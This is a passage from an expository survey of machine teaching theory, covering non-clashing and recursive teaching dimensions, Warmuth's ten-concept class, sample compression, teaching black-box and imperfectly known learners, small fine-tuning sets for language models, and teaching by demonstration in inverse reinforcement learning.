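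Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles introduced *non-clashing teaching* in 2019. The teacher assigns each concept a lesson that agrees with it, without using layers or a ranking. Two concepts *clash* if each also agrees with the other's lesson. The *non-clashing teaching dimension* (NCTD) is the smallest lesson size that lets the teacher avoid all clashes. The panel's lessons from recursive teaching don't clash, because the concept with no fault does not agree with "switch 3 is faulty". The panel's NCTD is therefore also 1.

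When the teacher delivers each lesson all at once, the lessons pass the Goldman–Mathias test exactly when no two concepts clash. If two concepts clash, both agree with their two lessons combined, so the learner would have to settle on both from the same examples. If no concepts clash, the learner can look for a concept that agrees with everything it has seen and whose whole lesson is among the examples. There can't be two such concepts, because they would clash. Non-clashing teaching therefore needs the fewest examples of any model that passes the test. In *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*, Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) take this result as the main reason to study non-clashing teaching.

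It can need fewer examples than recursive teaching. Consider the four labellings of two points. Recursive teaching takes two examples, but these lessons have only one each:

- for 00, the first point is 0
- for 01, the second point is 1
- for 11, the first point is 1
- for 10, the second point is 0

The lesson for 00 also fits 01, but the lesson for 01 does not fit 00, so the two don't clash. Likewise, the lesson for 01 fits 11, the lesson for 11 fits 10, and the lesson for 10 fits 00. A learner with a ranking could not use these lessons, because it would have to prefer 00 to 01, 01 to 11, 11 to 10, and 10 to 00.

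When the concepts are all 2ᵐ labellings of m points, a teacher can pair up the points and use this trick on each pair, which halves the number of examples. The teacher can't do better, because two concepts that differ at a single point avoid a clash only if that point is in at least one of their lessons. Every concept has m such neighbours, and each pair of neighbours contains two concepts, so there are m/2 pairs per concept and the average lesson needs at least m/2 examples.

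Some researchers also restrict the teacher to positive examples, those with the label 1, which can greatly increase the number of examples needed. According to *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025), if the concepts are stretches of points around a ring, two examples are enough when both labels are allowed, but no fixed number is enough with positive examples only. Suppose the class contains the whole ring and every stretch that leaves out exactly one point. Only a positive example at the missing point distinguishes the whole ring from such a stretch, so the lesson for the whole ring must include every point. If negative examples are allowed, the teacher can instead show the missing point when teaching the shorter stretch.

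### How teaching compares with random examples

Unlike the classical teaching dimension, the RTD is closely tied to the VC dimension. Doliwa and colleagues show that it is no larger than the VC dimension in many natural classes. These include all classes of VC dimension 1 and all *intersection-closed* classes, such as boxes, where the overlap of two concepts is also a concept. This fits the intuition that a learner should not need more examples from a helpful teacher than it would need if they were chosen at random.

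For finite classes in general, it was not obvious that the VC dimension d limits the RTD at all. A simple argument gives a limit that depends on the number of concepts. If we pick a point on which the remaining concepts disagree, keep only the concepts with the less common label, and repeat, each step removes at least half the concepts. Starting from N concepts, one is left after at most log₂ N steps, and the labeled points used along the way form a teaching set for it. A class of a million concepts therefore always contains one that takes at most 19 examples to teach. The same argument applies to the concepts that remain after removing any layer, so the RTD is at most log₂ N.

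Moran and colleagues replaced log N with log log N, multiplied by a factor that is exponential in d. Chen, Cheng and Tang then removed the dependence on the number of concepts, and proved in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes* (2016) that the RTD is at most d·2ᵈ⁺¹. A year later Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, lowered this to

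RTD ≤ 39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

For d = 10, the limit fell from 20,480 to about 3,900. For d up to 7, the exponential formula still gives the smaller limit.

Hu and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the halving argument. They fix the labels of a group of points so that as few concepts as possible remain, and show that the remaining class can produce fewer patterns on any small set of points. They repeat this until a single concept is left. The number of steps is proportional to d, and each step uses up to a constant times d examples, so the bound is proportional to d². A linear bound would require each step to use a constant number of examples, which Hu and colleagues consider a different kind of problem. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) examines the limits of this greedy approach.

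It is still unknown whether the RTD is always at most a constant times d. Simon lists this among the main open problems about teaching, and proves the bound for two families of classes built from graphs, where the RTD is either d or d − 1. Because removing concepts never raises the VC dimension, the question reduces to whether every class of VC dimension d contains at least one concept with a teaching set of at most a constant times d examples.

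The constant would have to be at least 5/3, because Chen, Cheng and Tang used a computer search to find classes whose RTD is 5/3 of their VC dimension. For d = 2, the largest possible RTD is known only to be between 3 and 6, inclusive. Hu and colleagues also show that a large class of randomly chosen concepts almost always has an RTD below its VC dimension, so any counterexample would have to be very unusual.

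### Warmuth's class

The smallest class whose RTD exceeds its VC dimension comes from Manfred Warmuth. It has ten concepts on five points, which are easiest to picture in a ring. Five of the concepts are the rotations of 11000, and the other five are the rotations of 11010:

11000, 01100, 00110, 00011, 10001

11010, 01101, 10110, 01011, 10101

Its VC dimension is 2. Any three positions on the ring are either three in a row, or two neighbours and the point opposite them. Positions 1, 2 and 3 never have the pattern 111, because no concept has three 1s in a row. Positions 1, 2 and 4 never have the pattern 000, because the only 1s would then be at positions 3 and 5, which are not neighbours, and every concept has two 1s next to each other. The same is true of every rotation, so no three positions have all eight patterns.

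Any two positions do show all four patterns. Two positions on the ring are either neighbours or have one point between them, so up to rotation there are only two cases to check:

| Pattern | Concepts with this pattern at positions 1 and 2 | Concepts with this pattern at positions 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00110, 00011 | 00011, 01011 |
| 01 | 01100, 01101, 01011 | 01100, 00110, 01101 |
| 10 | 10001, 10110, 10101 | 11000, 10001, 11010 |
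| 11 | 11000, 11010 | 10110, 10101 |

Each pattern fits at least two concepts, so two examples can never identify a concept in this class. Even the easiest concept to teach needs three examples, and the recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is 3.

Doliwa and colleagues prove that no class with fewer than ten concepts or fewer than five points has an RTD above its VC dimension. They also combine independent copies of Warmuth's class. With k copies, the VC dimension is 2k and the RTD is 3k. The difference grows with k, but the ratio stays at 3/2, so this construction can't disprove the linear conjecture.

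### Can non-clashing teaching need more than d examples?

Non-clashing teaching never needs more examples than recursive teaching, because the lessons from recursive teaching don't clash. The quadratic bound therefore applies to the NCTD too. But nobody knows of a class whose NCTD is larger than its VC dimension, and several researchers have conjectured that none exists.

In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, Liu and Li (2026) announced a proof for all finite classes. They look at every set of d points and every pattern of labels on it. If only one concept has a given pattern, that pattern becomes the concept's lesson. They then remove all the concepts with lessons and repeat the search with the rest. The lessons can't clash, because each one rules out every other concept still present at that stage.

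For this to work, there must be something to remove in every round. Liu and Li claim in their Lemma 2 that at every stage, some pattern on d points belongs to exactly one concept, because otherwise the VC dimension would be at least d + 1. Warmuth's class is a counterexample. Its VC dimension is 2, yet every pattern on two points belongs to at least two concepts, as the table shows. The method therefore finds nothing to remove in the first round.

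An earlier result also shows that the lemma is false, without any need to check patterns. The method amounts to recursive teaching, since it removes concepts in rounds, each with a lesson that distinguishes it from the other remaining concepts. If the lemma were true, the RTD would never exceed the VC dimension, but Doliwa and colleagues had shown in 2014 that it sometimes does. Liu and Li illustrate the method on a class of ten concepts and four points, where it succeeds, as it must on any class with so few points.

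This refutes the proof but not the conjecture, which is true for Warmuth's class. The teacher can teach 11000 by showing that positions 1 and 2 are both 1, and 11010 by showing that positions 1 and 4 are both 1, then rotate these lessons to teach the other concepts. No other rotation of 11000 fits the lesson for 11000. The only other concept that fits the lesson for 11010 is 10110. Its own lesson is that positions 3 and 1 are both 1, which 11010 does not fit, so the two don't clash. A rotation of 11000 never fits the lesson for a rotation of 11010, because its two 1s are always neighbours and the two positions in the lesson never are. Two examples are enough for all ten concepts. As with the four labellings of two points, the lessons work because they form a circle, here one in which each lesson for a rotation of 11010 also fits the next rotation. A method that removes concepts in order can't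 reproduce this.

In October 2026, *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) still described the conjecture as open, but proved it for one family of classes. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and it is *planar* if one can draw it on paper without any lines crossing. Each concept in these classes is the closed neighbourhood of a point, meaning the point and all the points joined to it. Khazaliya and Kuske show that two examples per lesson are always enough if the graph is planar. The previous limit was five. This proves the conjecture for these classes, since a class of VC dimension 1 needs only one example.

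Bhore and colleagues point out that any finite concept class can be written as a set of closed neighbourhoods in some graph, so a proof for all such sets in all graphs, not just planar ones, would prove the whole conjecture.

### Sample compression

Teaching is closely related to *sample compression*, in which a compressor receives a labelled sample and keeps only a few of its examples, perhaps with a short string of extra bits. From these, a reconstructor must produce a rule that correctly labels every example in the original sample. Suppose the concepts are intervals on a line and the sample has 100 points. The compressor keeps the leftmost and rightmost points labelled 1, and the reconstructor labels everything between them 1 and everything else 0. If the sample contains no 1s, the compressor can keep a single point labelled 0.

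Littlestone and Warmuth introduced sample compression schemes in 1986 to explain why some algorithms generalise well. If k examples out of a large sample completely determine the rule, the algorithm could have produced relatively few rules, so it's unlikely that one of them fits all the other examples by luck. They also asked whether every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. Floyd and Warmuth later conjectured that a size proportional to d is enough.

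The panel of switches shows how close this is to teaching. If the sample contains a faulty switch, the compressor keeps that switch, and otherwise it keeps nothing. It doesn't need to keep the label, because the reconstructor can treat any switch it receives as faulty. A recursive teacher uses the same examples. The panel is a *maximum class*, meaning that it has as many concepts as its VC dimension and number of points allow. Doliwa and colleagues prove that the RTD of every finite maximum class equals its VC dimension. They also prove that one can convert suitable recursive teaching plans for such a class into compression schemes without labels, and vice versa.

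This suggested a way to prove both linear conjectures at once. If every class could be extended to a maximum class by adding concepts, while raising the VC dimension by at most a constant factor, the results for maximum classes would carry over to all classes. But Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that this is not always possible. *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* (2026) recounts that for some classes the VC dimension would have to grow exponentially.

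For thirty years nobody could show that there is always a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. Moran and Yehudayoff proved this in 2016, but the size of their scheme was exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that every class has a scheme that keeps on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits. An AI system called Cogentic, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof without hints about the approach, at a cost of about $344. The system's first scheme had a size on the order of d¹⁶, which it then improved in several steps. The human authors simplified the proof.

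In this scheme, the compressor and reconstructor first agree on an arbitrary order for all the concepts. Most of the examples the compressor keeps serve only as points, without their labels. For each way the class can label these points, the reconstructor takes the first concept in the order that labels them that way. A weighted vote of the resulting concepts determines every label.

The remaining examples, on the order of d log d, determine the weights. The compressor starts with equal weights, finds the example on which the committee does worst, keeps it with its label, and reduces the weight of the members that got it wrong. After enough rounds, averaging the weights from every round gives a vote that is right on the whole sample. The reconstructor can repeat this calculation from the stored examples.

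The hard part is choosing points that produce a good enough committee. The compressor adds them in batches of about d log d and provably needs at most about d log d batches, for a total of at most about d² log² d points. Floyd and Warmuth's linear conjecture remains open.

The new scheme doesn't improve the bounds on teaching. A compressor and a reconstructor may use any code, including the extra bits, whereas a teacher's lessons have to pass the Goldman–Mathias test. But the compressor can only keep examples from the sample it receives, while a teacher can use any point. Cai and colleagues compare their ordered list of concepts to recursive teaching, but their order is arbitrary, whereas a recursive teacher tailors the order to the class. For the RTD, they cite Hu and colleagues' quadratic bound.

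### Computing these numbers

Working out how many examples a teacher needs can be hard even for a small class, because finding the smallest classical teaching set is the NP-hard set cover problem described earlier.

The RTD is easier to compute, but computing it is still slow. By the halving argument, some concept always has a teaching set of at most log₂ N examples, so a computer only has to try sets up to that size. If n is the size of the table that lists all the concepts and their labels, this takes roughly n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. Manurangsi (2023), in *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension*, proved that no algorithm can do much better, assuming the *exponential time hypothesis*, the widely held belief that a standard problem in logic, 3-SAT, takes exponential time.

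The NCTD is harder, because the lessons depend on one another and the teacher can't settle them one layer at a time. Khazaliya and Kuske show that deciding whether one example per lesson is enough is NP-complete, even for neighbourhoods in planar graphs, where the NCTD is never more than two. For neighbourhoods in general graphs, Bhore and colleagues prove under the same hypothesis that this decision takes time exponential in the number of points.

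## Teaching a learner one does not fully know

The short lessons described so far work only if the teacher is right about the learner. In the ridge regression example, a teacher who expects a penalty of λ = 1 when it is 2 sends (1, 2), and the learner gets a slope of 2/3 instead of 1. The right example for that learner was (1, 3), but the teacher cannot tell this from the lesson.

A teacher who can use large inputs can greatly reduce the error this mistake causes. At x = 10, the correct label for λ = 1 is 10.1, and a learner with λ = 2 learns a slope of 0.99 from that example because the data outweigh the penalty. Some error always remains, as it does when two learners with different penalties learn from the same examples.

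Other wrong assumptions do more harm. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that gives every hypothesis a score and picks one with probability proportional to its score. Each example that contradicts a hypothesis multiplies that hypothesis's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. If the teacher aims for an error of 10 percent but misjudges the starting scores by up to 20 percent in either direction, the learner's error is at most 15 percent.

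A wrong estimate of the learning rate η is worse because the mistake compounds with every example. Suppose the learner starts with a 99 percent chance of picking a wrong hypothesis, and every example contradicts it. A teacher who thinks η is 0.5 expects ten examples to reduce that chance to about 9 percent. If η is really 0.1, the chance is still 97 percent after ten examples, and reducing it to 9 percent takes 66. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any misjudgement of η, however small, there are problems in which the learner's error stays at 50 percent or more. In their experiments, teaching failed mainly because the teacher misjudged when to stop. They suggest testing the learner during the lesson and stopping when it has learned enough.

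### Asking the learner

A test can also reveal what the teacher got wrong. If the teacher gives the ridge learner the example (1, 2) and then asks for a prediction at x = 1, an answer of 2/3 means that 2/(1 + λ) = 2/3, so λ = 2. A second copy of (1, 2) then brings the slope to 1.

If the answers are noisy, the choice of question matters. If the learner's prediction can be off by 0.1, an answer at x = 1 only shows that λ is between about 1.6 and 2.5, while an answer at x = 10 narrows it to between 1.96 and 2.05. The teacher is now learning about the learner, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using active learning to choose the questions.

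The teacher and the learner may also describe the same object differently. A teacher might describe a rectangle by its width and height, while the learner uses two other measurements that the teacher can't see. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows how to teach such a learner if its predictions are a weighted sum of its measurements and each of those is a weighted sum of the teacher's. The predictions are then a weighted sum of width and height, and the teacher can find both weights by asking two well-chosen questions. With d measurements, d questions are enough. The teacher uses the answers to build what the paper calls a virtual learner, which makes the same predictions as the real one but uses the teacher's measurements. The teacher then picks the example that would move the virtual learner closest to the target.

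If the teacher's and the learner's descriptions of the examples differ only by a rotation, the teacher can calculate how each example changes the real learner, so one exam at the start is enough. Otherwise the teacher has to repeat the exam in every round, although it can reuse the same questions. A learner that answers only yes or no reveals less, so the teacher has to estimate its weights. The method also assumes that the teacher knows which learning algorithm the learner runs.

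### Treating the learner as a black box

A teacher who doesn't know the algorithm can still try lessons and see how well each works. With the ridge learner whose λ is 2, the teacher could try labels of 2, 2.5 and 3 at x = 1, and would see errors of 0.33, 0.17 and 0. Each trial needs a learner that hasn't seen the earlier ones, which is easy to arrange with a program but not with a person.

Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, work out what a teacher can do if it knows only that the learner is consistent and that the target is among its hypotheses. Suppose every item has three features, and the learner classifies items by a threshold on one of them, but the teacher doesn't know which. The items (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1) are labeled 1, and the same items with minus signs are labeled 0. If the teacher knew the learner used the second feature, it would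 need only two examples, (2, 1, 3) and (−2, −1, −3), because they are closest to the boundary on that feature.

A teacher that doesn't know which feature the learner uses has to show all six items. If it leaves out (2, 1, 3), for example, a learner that uses the second feature could put its threshold at 1.5, because the other two positive items have values 2 and 3 on that feature. The learner would then get (2, 1, 3) wrong. With k features, the teacher has to show all 2k items, even though two would be enough for any particular learner.

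A teacher who can test the learner needs far fewer examples. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, the learner repeatedly hands over its current classifier, which the teacher can try on any item but can't look inside. The teacher doubles the weights of the items the classifier gets wrong until those weights add up to at least 1, and shows the learner an item once its weight passes a threshold drawn at random for that item. Items the learner keeps getting wrong are therefore the most likely to become examples. This is an online version of set cover, since the teacher can't list the wrong hypotheses in advance and instead deals with each one when the learner proposes it.

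If the best possible lesson has two examples, and there are a million items and a million hypotheses, this teacher needs at most about 720 examples on average and succeeds with at least 95 percent probability. But it also needs tens of millions of test questions, so the method suits programs better than people.

If the learner can also report when it is unsure, the teacher can ask about each item in random order and show only those on which the learner's remaining hypotheses disagree. For a threshold in the middle of a million items, the teacher must ask about all million but shows fewer than 30 on average, because an item is informative only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier item on its side.

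These guarantees assume that the learner can represent the target. *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022) describes later work by Cicalese and colleagues in which the learner may not be able to, and the teacher aims for a good approximation instead.

### When adapting helps a consistent learner

A black-box teacher needs the learner's answers because it doesn't know which hypotheses the learner is considering. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) ask whether the answers still help a teacher that does know. They compare an adaptive teacher, which sees the learner's current hypothesis before choosing each example, with one that fixes the whole sequence in advance. Both teachers know the learner's starting hypothesis and its preferences.

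For the classical consistent learner, adapting the lesson doesn't reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case. The version space depends only on the examples so far, which the teacher knows, and the lesson has to rule out every wrong hypothesis regardless of which one the learner currently holds. The same is true if the learner has a fixed ranking of hypotheses, as in preference-based teaching.

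Adapting can help only if the learner's preferences depend on its current hypothesis, for instance because it prefers small changes. There must also be ties in those preferences, so that the learner could move to more than one hypothesis next. Without ties, a teacher who knew the starting point could predict every step and would not need to watch the learner.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that draws one or two rectangles on a grid. Each example shows whether a particular cell is inside the target. The learner prefers to keep the same number of rectangles and to move as few edges as possible. Teaching is hard when the learner starts with two rectangles and the target is one. An adaptive teacher first shows cells that make the learner drop the extra rectangle, and then corrects the remaining one. A teacher with a fixed sequence must prepare for many more possibilities,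 and its disadvantage grows almost in proportion to the number of cells in the starting rectangles.

In an online experiment with 200 people, the adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer examples than either greedy set cover or random selection. Its advantage over greedy set cover was large when people had to go from two rectangles to one, but small when the target had two rectangles. In a separate experiment with 215 people, participants did prefer small changes, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that letting them drag the edges of rectangles they had already drawn may have encouraged such changes.

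### Examples in a prompt

A large language model can learn from examples placed in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, or through *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on the examples. There is no usable formula for either method, as there is for ridge regression, that predicts what the model will learn from a given set of examples.

The theory of consistent learners doesn't fit language models well either, because it assumes that the learner can always tell whether a hypothesis agrees with an example. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, drop this assumption. In their illustration, the target is "numbers ending in 7" and the teacher wants to rule out "prime numbers". The teacher can show that 27, which isn't prime, belongs to the target, or that 13, which is prime, does not. Either would be enough if the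 learner made no mistakes. But if the learner has a 10 percent chance of mistaking 27 for a prime and only a 1 percent chance of getting 13 wrong, the teacher would do better to show 13.

If a learner discards every hypothesis that seems to contradict an example, a single mistake can permanently eliminate the target. Telle and colleagues therefore also describe a "prudent" learner, which counts how many examples each hypothesis seems to fit and picks one with the highest count.

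A teacher can't guarantee that such a learner will find the exact target, so Telle and colleagues define *PAC teaching*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A lesson S meets the standard if

P[sim(L(S), c\*) ≥ q] ≥ p,

where c\* is the target, L(S) is the hypothesis that the learner picks, and sim is the share of cases on which the two agree. With q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the learner must have at least a 90 percent chance of picking a hypothesis that agrees with the target on at least 95 percent of cases. In ordinary PAC learning, the uncertainty comes from drawing the examples at random, whereas here it comes from the learner's own mistakes. If the learner will also be the one applying the rule, sim has to include the mistakes it will make then.

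Suppose two hypotheses disagree on both of two possible examples. When the learner checks a hypothesis, it makes a mistake 10 percent of the time on the first example and 20 percent on the second. The first example alone teaches the target with a probability of 0.9², or 81 percent, and the second alone with a probability of 0.8², or 64 percent. The two examples together teach it to a prudent learner with a probability of 89 percent.

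Extra examples can hurt a prudent learner even if its error rates are below one half and don't depend on the hypothesis, although Telle and colleagues state as a theorem that they never can. If the error rates on the two examples in the same problem are 1 percent and 49 percent, teaching succeeds 98 percent of the time with the first example alone, but only 75 percent of the time with both. This is because the learner counts both checks equally, although the second is hardly better than a coin flip. A teacher may therefore do better to leave out an example that the learner finds hard to check, even if showing it takes no effort.

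Telle and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, set to minimal reasoning effort. The hypotheses were "multiples of k" for k = 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the examples were the numbers from 1 to 1,000. For each number and each k, they asked the model 20 times whether k divides the number, and recorded how often it was wrong. Then, for each number divisible by exactly one of the five, they asked the model 100 times which one it was. When the checking errors were low, the model gave the wrong answer less than 10 percent of the time, and often never. A teacher who ignored checking errors could easily pick a number for which the model was wrong more than half the time, and sometimes always.

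This is an easy test for the theory, because the second question requires little more than the divisibility checks. In a harder version, the model needed two examples, one number that k divides and one that it doesn't, to identify the rule. The model made more errors, and its mistakes in checking divisibility predicted them less well. Telle and colleagues used two rules of thumb to pick pairs of examples, and the model was wrong 39 to 100 percent of the time on these pairs. Guessing at random among the five options would be wrong 80 percent of the time.

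The experiment used a weak model because stronger ones made almost no mistakes on these checks. It therefore doesn't show whether checking errors matter for stronger models. Testing that would require rules that are harder to check.

Measuring a model's weaknesses can also help when the lesson is written advice. In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) had one language model write advice to help another with multi-step tasks. A teacher that first tested the student's limits raised the student's success rate from 75 to 86 percent, compared with 81 percent for a teacher that was given only failed attempts. When Liu and Wu gave the teacher a deliberately false description of the student, none of its 48 pieces of advice improved the student's results on trial tasks. The system kept only advice that passed these trials, so the student did about as well as it had without teaching.

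### Small fine-tuning sets

In early 2025, two groups reported that about a thousand carefully chosen examples could greatly improve a language model's mathematical reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,000 questions and used a Google Gemini model to write out the reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer. They then sampled from the rest across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long solutions, until they had 1,000. One of those two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was also the learner, so testing the questions on it was a form of probing.

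They compared this set with other selections from the same questions on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and diversity | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
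| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for diversity only | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

On AIME 2024, the chosen set's lead over the random one is only four problems out of 30. On the two larger tests the lead is smaller, and the 95 percent confidence intervals reach zero. Training on the chosen set worked about as well as training on the full 59,000 examples and took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394. The evidence that careful selection saves computing time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats random selection.

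Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, picked 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on them. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. Fine-tuning the original model on 100,000 examples from another dataset instead lowered its score to 6.5 percent, but those solutions were of a different kind, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of examples. Fine-tuning it on a third dataset, with 114,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, raised the score to 50.2 percent.

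Ye and colleagues also ran more controlled comparisons with sets of 500 problems. When the problems stayed the same, better organised and more carefully checked solutions raised the AIME score by about 15 points. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions, harder problems raised it by 16.

### New skills or old ones?

Both groups think their examples mainly bring out abilities the model already had from *pretraining*, its initial training on a very large amount of text. Muennighoff and colleagues write that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability to reason. Their model improved even though only 54 percent of the solutions in their chosen set were correct. This fits their view and suggests that the model was learning to work through problems at length more than it was learning mathematical facts.

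Ye and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B, on their 817 examples. It scored 10.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1 percent for Qwen2.5. They attribute the difference to the better mathematics and code in the newer model's pretraining data. The result shows that the same examples can have very different effects depending on what the learner already knows. But it doesn't show that the examples taught Qwen2.5 nothing new, because a better-prepared learner may also learn new things more easily.

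If the groups are right, a thousand examples are enough because the learner already ranks the target highly, which is much the same reason that short lessons work in preference-based teaching. Examples in a prompt are a clearer case, since the model's parameters don't change and it can only use what it already learned in training.

However, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples does not achieve the best results that fine-tuning can. Muennighoff and colleagues report that their model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6 percent. The larger set came from a different teacher, which may explain part of the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could achieve the same result.

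*Z1* (2025) also found that more data helped. A coding model with 7 billion parameters had an average benchmark score of 48.5 after fine-tuning on 16,000 random examples, 50.1 after 64,000 and 53.1 after all 107,000. Since the smaller sets were random, a well-chosen one might have done better. The model is also much smaller than the one used for *s1* and *LIMO*, and may have had less existing ability for fine-tuning to bring out. The main results for *s1* and *LIMO* come from the teams that built the datasets, and both teams used the same Qwen2.5 model, so the results don't show how well such small sets would work for other models.

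## Teaching a goal by demonstration: inverse reinforcement learning

The learners described so far acquire a number, a boundary or a labelling rule. A teacher may instead want a learner to act well over many steps, as a driver does when crossing a city. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use this example to compare two ways of learning from an expert's routes. A learner that copies the expert's actions might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it won't know what to do at one the expert never visited. A learner that works out what the expert's routes have in common, such as high speed limits and few stop signs, can plan routes through streets it has never seen. This second approach is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the learner infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour.

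### Rewards and policies

The usual model of such tasks is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step an agent is in some state and chooses an action, which moves it to a new state with known probabilities. Each state gives a reward, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

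Most researchers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w·φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as the speed limit, and the weights w give the value of each feature. A policy's expected total reward is then w·μ, where μ is the policy's *feature counts*, meaning how much of each feature the agent expects to meet, with later encounters discounted.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour. There are always many such rewards. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal, and doubling every reward doesn't change any decision. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does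 not identify the reward. IRL algorithms therefore need a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Some pick the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin, and others pick the explanation that assumes the least beyond the data.

IRL is the learner's problem. Machine teaching adds a teacher who knows the true weights w\* and chooses which demonstrations the learner gets. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for the smallest set of demonstrations that keeps the following loss below a tolerance ε:

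Loss = w\*·(μ\* − μ̂).

Here μ\* denotes the feature counts of the teacher's policy, and μ̂ those of the policy optimal under the learner's inferred reward. The loss compares the two policies under the teacher's reward. The learner's weights may be very different from w\*, as long as they lead to the right behaviour.

### The rewards that give the right policy

The set of rewards under which a policy is optimal is its *behavioural equivalence class*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first described this set, and with linear rewards it has a simple shape. Suppose the policy takes action a in state s. For the policy to be optimal, taking a must be worth at least as much as taking any other action b and following the policy afterwards. If μ(s, a) and μ(s, b) are the feature counts that result from the two choices, this means

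w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Each such inequality restricts the weights to a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The equivalence class is the overlap of the half-spaces for all states and all alternative actions. The learner gets only the half-spaces for the states that the demonstration passes through.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell is the goal, where the episode ends. The top middle cell is grey and the rest, including the goal, are white. The two features are the colours, and γ = 0.9. From the top right cell, the teacher's policy goes down, left along the bottom row and up to the goal, avoiding the grey cell.

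This detour visits five white cells, for a discounted count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.10. The short route has a white count of 1.81 and a grey count of 0.9. The detour is at least as good if

4.10 w(white) ≥ 1.81 w(white) + 0.9 w(grey),

which simplifies to w(grey) ≤ 2.539 w(white). The only other inequality that matters is w(white) ≤ 0, because if white cells paid a reward, the agent would do better to stay away from the goal. So if a white cell costs 1, the grey cell must cost at least 2.539. It could cost 3 or 100 without changing the policy.

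A single demonstration from the top right establishes both inequalities. One from the bottom right is also optimal but teaches less, because the routes through the grey cell and around it are equally long from there. The learner finds out only that grey is no better than white. It could conclude that both cost 1, and would then walk through the grey cell when it starts in the top right. If the grey cell really costs 5, that route costs 6.31 instead of 4.10.

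Brown and Niekum state that any reward in the equivalence class gives zero loss, unless it is the same in every state. This isn't quite true at the edges of the class, where actions tie. Suppose the reward is 0 in white cells and −1 in the grey cell. The teacher's policy is optimal under this reward, but so is wandering among the white cells forever, which would give a total reward of −10 if the true reward in each white cell is −1. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, avoid this problem by using a learner that looks for a reward under which each demonstrated action is better than the alternatives by a fixed margin.

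### Shrinking the set of possible rewards

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first algorithm for choosing demonstrations. The algorithm measures the learner's uncertainty by the volume of the set of weights that fit the demonstrations. To estimate this volume, the teacher draws many random weight vectors, with each weight between −1 and 1, and computes the share that satisfies every inequality so far. It then tries each possible demonstration, adds the one that reduces this share the most, and repeats until the share falls below a threshold.

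In the six-cell grid, a demonstration from the bottom right leaves 12.5 percent of the weights and one from the top right leaves 4.9 percent, so the algorithm picks the top right. The stopping threshold is harder to get right because it depends on the size of the equivalence class, which differs from problem to problem. If the threshold is 4 percent, the algorithm never stops, because even a perfect lesson leaves 4.9 percent. If it is 15 percent, the algorithm would accept the bottom-right demonstration as a complete lesson if no other were available.

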